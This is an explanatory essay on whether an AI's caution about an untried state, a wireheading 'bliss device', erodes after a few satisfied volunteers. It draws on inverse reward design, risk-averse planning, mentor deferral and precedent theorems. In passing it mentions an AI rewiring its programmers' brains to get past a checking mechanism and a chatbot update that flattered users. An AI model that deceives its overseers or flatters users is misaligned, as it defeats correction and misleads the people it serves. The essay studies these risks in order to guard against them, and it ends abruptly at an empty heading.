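# Whether an AI's Caution About a Novel State Survives the First Human Trials

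## What is the argument that a few trials would end an AI's caution?

In preference learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, ratings and statements, so nobody has to specify the goal in advance. It works best where there is plenty of this evidence, and less well for conditions that no person has ever been in, because no past choice or report bears on them directly. Some researchers would have the system treat such conditions with caution and avoid them. But this caution is based on a lack of evidence. If a few people enter the condition and say they are satisfied, the system has evidence it lacked before and may no longer have a reason to avoid the condition.

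The example is permanent bliss from a device that acts on the brain. A few satisfied users might matter a great deal because of how an AI represents what people want and its own doubts about what they want.

### Rewards, and doubts about rewards

A reward function is an AI's numerical score for how good each outcome is for people, and the AI learns it from human data. To train a chatbot, people usually compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns from the comparisons to score any answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, says that at best this reduces many dimensions of preference to one number. It also warns that human preferences drift constantly with experience.

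A single score also doesn't show how far to trust it. The model returns the same kind of number for a familiar request as for something unlike anything in its data. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) covers several alternatives, including Bayesian reward models, which keep a range of candidate reward functions and assign a probability to each. The AI's posterior is the set of these probabilities after it has taken the evidence into account.

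Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, worked through the mechanics on a language model. They started from a prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence comes in, under which no feature of a text mattered more than any other. The evidence was pairs of text completions, one from a model with training against toxic language and one from the same model without it. Each pair raises the probability of some reward functions and lowers that of others, by Bayes' theorem:

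$$P(R \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

Here *R* is a candidate reward function. The posterior from one batch of pairs serves as the prior for the next. If the batches agree, the posterior narrows, and Bou and colleagues measure this with a single number for how widely the candidates are spread. If the posterior widens again, the evidence conflicts or the model is wrong. Bou and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the true reward, so they could compare a model trained on the inferred reward with one trained on the true reward, a check that few real cases allow. The two models were much alike. A narrow posterior shows only that the AI is confident. They needed the classifier to show that this confidence was justified, and nobody has such a classifier for permanent bliss.

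Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes rebuilding the field around uncertainty of this kind. The machine is meant to pursue human objectives without knowing what they are. It starts with a prior over the human reward function and updates it from what people do, including their commands, permissions and inaction. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about what people prefer. A machine in this position has some reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off.

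Russell remarks in passing that if no further evidence could ever settle a machine's doubt about its objective, the machine could average over the possibilities and act on the average as if it were a known goal. So for a machine that maximises expected value, doubt about the objective matters only while more evidence can arrive, and satisfied volunteers are evidence of this kind.

### A state with no record

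A novel state is a condition no person has been in, so no past choice or report bears on it directly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer has only lawns and dirt paths in mind. Her reward function leaves out lava because she never expected any. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour wherever there is no lava, so the robot cannot infer which of the two she meant from anything she did on lava-free ground.

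Another of their test cases is closer to the case of bliss. During training, two sensors always gave the same reading of which ground was grass and which was the target. In the test, some patches registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other, and the training gave no basis for choosing between the readings. Feeling satisfied and having a life that goes well may be related in the same way. They usually occur together in ordinary life, so a record of human choices is poor evidence of which one people wanted. A device that produces the feeling directly can give people the feeling without the good life.

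This argument can be taken too far, because experience of familiar cases does constrain behaviour in unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the example of an unguarded albino snake. Hardly anyone has had the chance to steal one, yet a person with ordinary moral experience knows not to. The paper uses the example to challenge a mathematical argument about AIs that resist shutdown, which assumes that training leaves behaviour in new states entirely open. It calls this assumption implausible for today's leading systems, and that seems right. An AI trained on human writing will have read many opinions about lives of pure pleasure, so its training will already have partly shaped how it responds to the bliss device.

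Still, the snake is an easy case, because all the familiar considerations about theft support the same conclusion, while those about bliss conflict. *Concept extrapolation* means extending an AI's concepts sensibly to new situations. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of a hot-dog detector that encounters a new combination of sausage and bread. How an AI classifies that combination may not matter much, but how it extends values does. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes human values in new situations as under-defined, though not undefined. People usually extend their values without disaster, and they rarely conclude that wireheading is the moral thing to do. But their conclusions can depend on which analogy they thought of first or how they heard about the scenario.

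The AI also can't get the answer by asking, since people who have never been in the state don't know either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a milder version of this problem, in which a learner chooses actions while still finding out what is rewarding, and an observer who sees only the actions tries to infer the learner's reward function. That learner receives rewards to learn from, whereas learning about a novel state can't begin until somebody enters it.

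### The bliss device and the dopamine drip

Wireheading a person means producing pleasure or satisfaction directly in their brain, regardless of what happens in the rest of their life. The word comes by analogy from an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how the rats in it could push a button to stimulate a wire in the reward centre of their own brains. AI researchers more often use the word for a fault in machines. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses "wireheading problem" to mean an AI's incentive to shortcut its own reward sensor. Tomasik (2014) discusses both kinds, counting drugs and electrical brain stimulation as the human forms. He observes that people who care about their children or about real achievement would refuse a machine that merely made them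 believe all was well, but would have no complaint if they were put in it anyway.

Suppose a device induces steady bliss and can run for the rest of a person's life. Its value is how much better or worse it is for the person than the life they would otherwise have had, which counts as zero. Before anyone has tried it, an AI's posterior might put half its probability on reward functions that rate the device at +10 and half on reward functions that rate it at −10. The average is zero, but this is different from knowing that the device makes no difference. A cautious agent avoids options of uncertain value, usually by judging them on their worst plausible value, so it would hold back because of the −10.

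The device derives from a 2012 *New Yorker* piece in which Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gave the scenario its nickname and argued that an AI clever enough to be unstoppable could not also believe that benevolence means forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore added that any sensible design would include "checking code" to compare the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended, and that the programmers would reject the drip. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already suggested that an AI might get round such a check by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. In reply, Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to check before it acts would rewire them before asking. Sotala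 (2015), in *Maverick Nanny and Danger Theses*, agreed that the literal scenario was unrealistic, but thought an AI might show human-like values in testing and later generalise them in ways most people would not want.

### The trial loop

Loosemore's objection is effective against an AI that imposes the drip and never listens to people. It is much weaker against the following sequence, in which the AI forces nobody to use the device and listens to everyone who has tried it.

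1. The AI is unsure how good the bliss device is for people, so it holds back.
2. Some people volunteer to try the device.
3. The volunteers report that they are satisfied.
4. Their reports reduce the AI's uncertainty, in the device's favour.
5. The AI, now confident enough, offers or promotes the device widely.
6. More people enter the state and more reports arrive, which takes the argument back to premise 4.

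This cycle is the trial loop, and the AI doesn't have to start it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent too pessimistic to experiment with wireheading its own rewards, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would try it to find out what happens. But an AI's pessimism restrains only the AI, and premise 2 requires just a working device and a few curious people.

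Something like the loop has already happened on a small scale, with people rather than an AI making the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users before releasing it. They seemed to like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of what is good for them, and it launched the update on the basis of the users' response. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by 28 April OpenAI was withdrawing the update. It later called the launch the wrong decision. OpenAI could watch what followed and restore the old version in about a day, but a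 population using the bliss device might report only good experiences, and there may be no way to return them to their earlier state.

Learning from volunteers can still be the right approach. If the true value of the device is +10, an AI that discovers this and offers the device widely is doing what its designers wanted. An AI that kept refusing would deny people a great benefit, so remaining uncertain can do harm, as can reaching the wrong conclusion. Surgeons adopted general anaesthesia through a similar loop of trials in the 1840s, and few people now regret that they did.

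The worry is that the loop might run the same way for a device worth −10. By Bayes' theorem, a report of satisfaction raises the odds that the device is good only to the extent that the report is more likely if the device is good than if it is bad. If the device makes people say they are satisfied in either case, an AI that understands this will learn almost nothing from their reports. An AI that takes the reports at face value will grow steadily more confident that the device is good, and would grow just as confident if it were worth −10.

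People draw two conclusions from the loop and often conflate them. One is that caution ends after a few trials. The other is that caution only postpones an outcome that accumulating data and growing capability will bring anyway. Either could be true without the other. The outcome could still be inevitable if it took ten thousand volunteers to persuade the AI instead of ten. And a few trials might end the caution of an AI that would have stayed cautious forever if nobody had volunteered, in which case the outcome was not inevitable.

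The second conclusion can also draw on considerations outside the loop. A more capable AI might predict what people would report before they try the device, or it might build a better device. But this conclusion is also harder to establish, because the evidence has to keep arriving, keep supporting the same answer, and leave no residual doubt, which is uncertainty that more evidence of the same kind cannot remove.

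Some of the premises are more secure than others. Premise 1, that an unsure AI holds back, is true only of some designs. Premise 3, that volunteers will report satisfaction, can be partly checked against records of what people said and did when drugs or electrodes induced pleasure in them. The argument depends most on premise 4, that reports reduce the AI's uncertainty. This premise raises the questions of how much one good trial should change the AI's beliefs, whether people can vouch for a state that has altered their judgement, and which verdict counts if they thought otherwise before or after the trial.

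In premise 5, the AI generalizes from a few volunteers to the public, who may be quite unlike them, and perhaps from a mild device to a much stronger one. A firm rule about consent or reversibility could stop the AI at that step, however confident it had become. In premise 6, the number of users becomes evidence in itself, on the assumption that people enter the state because they want it. Some may instead enter because the AI recommended it or because their friends already have.

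## Why would an uncertain AI avoid an untried state?

An AI that is unsure about the bliss device will avoid it only if its design preserves that uncertainty through training, rather than leaving the AI with a confident but baseless score for the device, and includes a rule for choosing that counts uncertainty against an option. Inverse reward design, the method behind the lava example, does both, and its mathematics is simple enough to show where the caution comes from.

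### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Normally a designer writes a reward function and the AI maximises it. In inverse reward design, the AI treats the function she wrote as a proxy: evidence about her true reward function, which may be different. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she had a particular training environment in mind and that the proxy leads to good behaviour there. The AI works out how it would behave in that environment if it maximised the proxy. It then calculates how good this behaviour would be according to each candidate for the true reward function. The better the behaviour scores, the more likely it is that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy:

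$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training}\big)$$

The number β stands for the designer's skill. If β is zero, the proxy carries no information about what she wanted, and if β is large, the AI assumes she wrote nearly the best proxy available. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior over true reward functions. The constant of proportionality differs between candidates because it depends on how well the other proxies she might have written would have scored. Without it, a candidate that rewarded all behaviour highly would seem to explain any proxy. Summing over every possible proxy is impractical, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the constant, either from a sample of proxies or by treating the proxy as if she had demonstrated the behaviour β times.

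In the model, a reward function is a set of weights, one for each feature of the world. An outcome's score is the sum of each weight times the amount of its feature. Because training contains no lava, the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and never affects the score, so the AI finishes training with the same beliefs about lava that it started with.

The same would happen with the bliss device if it had its own weight. A million records of ordinary choices would not include the device, so they would leave the even split between +10 and −10 unchanged. The first volunteer would provide the first evidence about that weight. But this holds only if the device's weight is independent of the others in the AI's prior. If the prior ties it to the weight on everyday pleasure, the AI will draw conclusions about permanent bliss from records of people enjoying meals.

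### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves one square at a time towards a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the robot had never encountered. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

In the easier versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw readings per square, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. She wanted the rewards to be +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and in one version she fitted her proxy reward to 1,000 examples of those three. A robot that took the proxy literally gave lava squares an arbitrary score and drove into them more often than a robot that combined inverse reward design with cautious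 planning. With separate terrain indicators, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava.

The agent did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward function received only that label. The classifier had to give lava one of the three labels, and there was a fair chance it would label some lava "target". An AI could make the same mistake with bliss. If it classifies the device as "happiness" before evaluating it, much of its doubt is lost before planning starts, and careful planning can do little to restore it.

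### Why doubt alone changes nothing

An AI's lasting uncertainty may have no effect on its behaviour if, as in Russell's remark, it simply acts on the average of the candidate values. Suppose the AI gives a 60% probability to +10 and 40% to −10. The average is +2, so it would promote the device just as if it knew the value was +2, despite the 40% chance of disaster.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a different rule, in which the robot drew a sample of candidates from the posterior and chose the path with the best worst-case score. Under this rule the device scores −10, which is worse than ordinary life. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiplier of 0.1, the device at 60% scores 2 − 9.6 = −7.6, so the AI still avoids it.

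These rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula for the reward that a cautious system should act on:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

Here *r* is the uncertain reward, the average runs over the AI's posterior, and τ sets how closely the AI sticks to that posterior. The result approaches the plain average as τ grows and the worst case as τ shrinks towards zero. If the posterior is a bell curve, the formula gives exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. For a device with even odds of +10 and −10, the result is about −0.5 at τ = 100, −4.3 at τ = 10 and −9.3 at τ = 1. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, with both minus signs removed, in which doubt raises the reward. If the designers chose that version, the same device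 would be worth +4.3 at τ = 10, and the AI would seek it out.

A worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores doesn't change what an averaging AI chooses, but it may change what a worst-case planner chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the scores are shifted so that the second is worth zero under every candidate. The planner will then take the first action only if it scores above zero under every candidate, so the action set to zero becomes the default. They compared three reference points: the robot's starting state, its typical behaviour in training, and the range of paths open to it. Typical training behaviour worked best in Lavaland, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

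For the bliss device, the choice of reference point could matter more than the degree of caution. If ordinary life is set at zero, a worst-case AI won't put people on the device. If the current state is the reference point and most people are already on the device, an AI following the same rule will leave them there, because under some candidates they would be worse off without it.

An averaging AI can also be cautious if it believes that the unknown might be bad enough. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for a reward of −*L*, a large negative number. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards from familiar plans, it has little to gain and much to lose from a new one. If *L* is 1,000, a 1% chance of that outcome lowers a new plan's average reward to about −9, even if the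 plan would otherwise earn the maximum. When the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor, which is a trusted person or AI policy. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent won't trigger a simple kind of event before a mentor has, but their proof doesn't cover what the agent does afterward.

This caution depends on possible rewards extending further below ordinary life than above it. If the prior allowed bliss to be as far above ordinary life as −*L* is below it, the two extremes could cancel out, and the agent would go back to weighing averages. People who favour the device would argue for such a prior.

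### Learning to ask for help

A designer can't list every strange situation in advance, so it would help if an AI could work out for itself when to be careful. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested this with images of handwritten digits. A correct label earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned nothing. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earned 0.25, but the AI had to discover this from experience. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards, each from a different random starting point. The networks agreed about digits but could disagree about other images, and the spread of their predictions served as a rough posterior.

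A rule called *k*-of-*N* turns the spread in the networks' ratings into caution. In each round the algorithm draws *N* of the networks and improves the AI's policy against the *k* that rate it worst. One-of-20 is close to worst-case planning, while 20-of-20 is ordinary averaging.

They then showed the system pictures of clothes and letters. When it handled each image separately, the one-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. A greedy policy, which relied on one network's estimates, asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing. The caution had little downside on familiar images. The one-of-20 policy asked for help with only 2% of ordinary digits, and every policy labelled at least 96% of them correctly.

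These results are encouraging, but the caution was fragile in ways that would matter for bliss. When a single policy had to do well across a collection of images, the most cautious version asked for help on 29% of the clothing and about 6% of the letters. The algorithm was then guarding against networks that were bad on average across the collection, so uncertainty about any one image counted for less. An AI that treats the bliss device as one item in a large plan could lose its caution in the same way. The letters that the policy labelled with confidence were also ones that look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*. Permanent bliss may resemble ordinary happiness about as closely, so an AI might not be cautious about it either.

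The method also needs a safe option that the AI has good reason to trust. When the networks had only 1% of the digits to learn from, they had not yet learned that asking for help gave a steady reward, and they showed no caution. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the *k*-of-*N* rule to novel states whose reward the agent may never be able to estimate accurately. An AI that can't tell whether a contented volunteer is living well is in a similar position.

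### Penalties for doubt in language models

The standard ways of training chatbots on human preferences have no such rule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) observes that these methods maximise the estimated reward as if it were the true reward. Several recent methods add a penalty. The method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for example, lowers rewards in directions that the model's earlier fine-tuning data left uncertain.

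*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests a penalty for novelty. The system writes many answers to a question and picks the one that a reward model scores highest. The more answers it writes, the more likely one is to earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the system subtracts a penalty from its score. On grade-school maths problems, with 512 answers to choose from, accuracy was 71.5% without the penalty and 81.1% with it.

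The penalty added about as many percentage points on a set of varied reasoning tasks that weren't used to train the small network, but from a much lower starting point. The reward model alone picked a correct answer 1.7% of the time, and adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did better still, at 22.1%. A learned reward can evidently do more harm than good far from its training data, which is a good reason to distrust a high score for permanent bliss.

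However, a novelty penalty measures only how unfamiliar something is. Yu and colleagues train their small network once and don't update it. If engineers kept retraining a similar network on records of people using the bliss device, the device would become less novel with every user, and the penalty would shrink even if all the users were miserable.

Penalties based on disagreement are also only as good as the posterior behind them, as Hahami and colleagues stress, and a group of reward models can share the same faults. Models that all learned about happiness from similar human writing might agree about the device without good reason, and the penalty would then be close to zero.

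### A default against strange situations

Stuart Armstrong proposed a form of caution that doesn't depend on the AI noticing its own doubt. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) considers worlds in which ideas that normally go together no longer do, such as one with a race bred to be willing slaves, or one with Douglas Adams's cow that wants people to eat it. Once such beings exist, some immediate choices are easy, since there is no point in freeing slaves who want to remain slaves. Armstrong thinks there is still a good case for never creating the situation. His proposed rule automatically penalizes any situation in which the usual associations of a strong preference no longer hold.

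Permanent bliss fits this description well, since the device could make people satisfied without giving them good lives. Armstrong's argument also explains why refusing to build the device is consistent with hesitating to disconnect a contented user.

The designers add the penalty, and the people whose values the AI is learning might not agree with it. Armstrong accepts that it overrides their preferences to some extent and describes it as an explicit bias towards the status quo. But the penalty applies "initially at least", and other considerations can outweigh it. Armstrong's example is the breakdown of old associations around sexuality, a change that people might well endorse on reflection. This qualification is sensible, because without it the penalty would discourage a good deal of moral progress. The considerations Armstrong has in mind are people's other preferences, including those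 about how their values should change. An AI might well count the reports of satisfied volunteers among these, so the trial loop could help outweigh the penalty.

One commenter on the proposal thought a separate rule might be unnecessary. An AI that is good at maximising will bring about whatever situation it rates highest. If it greatly overrates one strange situation among many, people will get that one, whereas if it underrates one, they only miss an opportunity. An AI that allowed for this would already give lower ratings to situations it was unsure about.

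### The cost of caution, and asking instead

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It would steer around lava, but also around "a giant pot of gold". Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, uses "blindness to success" for a severe form of this, in which the agent stays where its rewards are certain and ignores its goal. With a heavy enough penalty, it might even prefer an action known to be harmful to a good one whose reward is uncertain.

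Researchers usually want the caution to fade as the AI learns. In Liampas's simulations, the cautious planner at first earned much less than the best possible reward, and the gap closed abruptly once the AI was almost sure of the true reward function. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) tie the strength of an agent's caution to how much it has left to learn about its surroundings, rather than about its reward. In their example, an agent can cross a bridge by crawling, which is slow but safe, or by sprinting, which ends in a fall if conditions are hostile. It crawls until it is about 98.3% confident that conditions are benign, and then it sprints. An agent that only maximised expected reward would switch at the same point, because caution lowers the value of both options equally here. The threshold is high because a fall brings a penalty of 1,000,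 while reaching the other side earns 100.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer further questions as a remedy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with the example of an assistant that books flights. Alice's reward function penalises price and stopovers, but she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and nothing in training revealed the gap. The AI therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to book a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to book an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the AI learns something that her original function left out. In tests with simulated designers, a series of these questions led to better choices in new environments than plain inverse reward design did. The method works for flights because Alice already knows that she dislikes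 flying at night, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about permanent bliss.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, go further and ask about situations that haven't happened. Their method, ReQueST, uses a model of the environment to generate imaginary behaviour, which a person labels good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of case: those its reward models disagree about, those they rate highest, those they rate lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. Labelling the high-rated cases lets the person catch a mistaken high score before the AI acts on it.

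In one test, an agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that learned only from real behaviour in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. If this worked for bliss, an AI could settle its doubts by describing the device to people, without anyone having to try it.

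The method probably wouldn't work as well with real users. The users in these experiments were programs that already had the true reward function, so they could label the trap correctly without having been in it. Reddy and colleagues assume that a real user could judge what the method shows them, but acknowledge that this may fail for complex tasks, such as a long course of drug treatment. They also found that unrealistic cases can be hard to interpret. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when it kept to realistic driving. A realistic picture of permanent bliss, however, would need a model of a state that no one has been in.

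The AI can still learn something by asking people to imagine life on the device. They can judge many of the outward facts, such as whether a user still looks after their children, and a refusal on those grounds is evidence for the AI. But they can't report what the bliss would be like or whether they would come to think it worth what they gave up. After asking all the useful questions, the AI will still have some doubt about the device, and the obvious way to reduce it further is for somebody to try it.

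## How much caution survives the first successful trial?

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the bliss device is good for people. A volunteer tries it and says she is satisfied. The AI expected such a report with probability 0.95 if the device is good and 0.10 if it is bad, so by Bayes' theorem her report multiplies the odds that it is good by 9.5, from 3:7 to about 4:1. Each further report like hers multiplies the odds by 9.5 again.

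| Satisfied volunteers | Probability that the device is good | Average value | Average minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −4.0 | −12.4 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +6.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.975 | +9.5 | +8.5 |
| 3 | 0.997 | +9.9 | +9.8 |

As before, a good device is worth +10, a bad one −10 and ordinary life zero. An AI that maximises the average would promote the device after one volunteer, and one that also subtracts a penalty for variance would wait for the second. Demanding more confidence adds little delay, since the AI would need four volunteers to pass 99.9% and seven to pass 99.9999%. An AI that judged the device by the worst value with any probability would never promote it, but it would also reject almost every other action.

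The update is this fast because we assume that the reports are honest and that whatever misled one volunteer would not mislead them all. By honest, we mean that a bad device would usually produce complaints, rather than altering its users' judgement so that they praise it.

### Too many satisfied volunteers

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out what happens when independence fails. In one example, a witness at a police identity parade picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then allow a 1% chance that the parade is biased, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the initial probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each additional witness who agrees lowers it, because real witnesses make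 mistakes and a long run of agreement suggests bias.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared fault, such as a leading questionnaire, makes every volunteer report satisfaction whether or not the device is good. With the other figures unchanged, the AI's confidence peaks at about 97% after four satisfied volunteers. After a hundred satisfied volunteers and no complaints, it falls to about 40%. Oddly, a single complaint at that point would make the AI almost certain that the device is good, because it would rule out the fault.

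An AI that required 99% confidence would never reach it from unanimous reports, so this is a case of residual doubt. This result depends on the fault making the reports completely uninformative. Gunn and colleagues point out that if a faulty test still carries a little information, confidence falls for a while and then climbs back towards certainty.

### An agent that respects precedent

So far the AI has had only two hypotheses, that the device is good and that it is bad, so a good result for one volunteer has counted as evidence that every possible use is good. The agent in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* instead has a large collection of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from any series of actions. The agent selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most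 probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected reward among those models. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An agent like this seldom tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor that can choose actions on its behalf. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and consults the mentor less and less. The design is idealised, and its calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

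Let *E* be an event that has never happened, such as a person entering permanent bliss. In what they call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the first to cause *E*, with at least this probability:

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here μ is the true world-model, *w*(μ) is its prior probability and *c<sub>E</sub>* is a positive constant that depends on the event *E*. The designers don't have to define *E* or know that it is dangerous. *E* only has to be something a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory.

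The proof relies on another world-model, μ<sub>E</sub>, which matches the true one until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, the two models make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed at *c<sub>E</sub>*. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100. If β is close enough to 1, μ<sub>E</sub> will therefore almost certainly stay among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to its mentor.

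### What one trial uses up

The theorem doesn't stop the mentor from causing *E*, and a volunteer might try the device without asking anyone. Once one person has entered, every plan is worth zero under μ<sub>E</sub>, so the agent lets its mentor choose the next action. Because μ<sub>E</sub> predicted a reward of exactly zero, any positive reward then refutes it at once and permanently, even though no amount of ordinary experience could have made it less likely.

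Even a trial that goes badly can refute μ<sub>E</sub>. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive number, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would refute it just as a rise would. The agent could still learn that the device was a bad idea, but only if the reward fell, and a reward based on volunteers' reports might go up instead.

However, *E* was only one event, and others remain unprecedented after the first trial, such as a thousandth person entering the state, someone staying in it for ten years, or someone entering it irreversibly. Each has its own pessimistic model. One such model matches the true model until the thousandth person enters, then predicts zero reward. Both models predict the first volunteer's good result equally well, so that result is no evidence against the pessimistic one, and the theorem still applies.

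But the guarantee is weaker for events that take longer to describe. In the bound, *c<sub>E</sub>* times *w*(μ) is the prior probability of μ<sub>E</sub>. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard prior in which every extra bit in a model's program halves its probability. Suppose the true model has a prior of 0.1 and adding "zero reward once anyone enters" takes 10 more bits. (A real description of bliss would be much longer.) The pessimistic model then has a prior of about 1 in 10,000. With β at 0.999999, the agent has at most about a 1% chance of being the first to cause the event.

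If it takes another 20 bits to specify a thousand people, ten years and no way to reverse the change, the prior falls to about 1 in 10 billion. At the same β, the formula then gives a number far below zero, which guarantees nothing. The agent might still hold back, but nobody could prove it would.

Ebtekar and Cohen's "golden handcuffs" agent, which allows for a possible reward of −*L*, loses its caution more gradually. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it will not itself cause an event for the *n*th time unless

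$$n \log^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

where *K*(*E*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, *C* is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the agent leaves the first 36 occurrences to its mentors. One more bit of description reduces this to 23, and with ten more bits the guarantee doesn't cover even the first.

The formula ignores how well the earlier occurrences went, so three trials that pleased the volunteers count the same as three that made them miserable. But if mentors ran 36 trials, the guarantee would no longer cover that event. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the expected number of times the agent defers for safety over its lifetime is finite.

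New events that are easy to describe keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The first use of the bliss device by a child and its first adoption by a town would both be new and easy to describe.

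### How the AI describes the trial

How much caution remains therefore depends on what kinds of event the trial counts as. Nobody has to decide this for Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent, because it considers every event that its models can recognise and gives more weight to the simple ones. A practical AI would probably have to work with the features its designers chose. If it records only whether a person is on the device, the first volunteer sets a precedent for everyone. Recording the dose, the duration, the number of users and whether they can leave as well would limit that precedent to a few similar cases. But an AI that recorded so much detail that every person was a new kind of case would learn nothing from any trial.

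Some designs use a measure of distance instead. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked a mentor about, and otherwise it asks. It never observes rewards, on the grounds that in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but never how likely it was. So the volunteers' satisfaction could not make this agent less cautious. But one approval from the mentor could lead it to treat the device as familiar for everyone whose case was close enough by the distance measure its designers chose.

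An agent that asks for help also has to stop asking at some point to be useful. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It also gives an algorithm that asks less and less often and still avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, provided the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn. That assumption may be reasonable for driving, but it is harder to believe for permanent bliss, where the mentor may have no settled way of deciding.

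### Why an AI might want the trial

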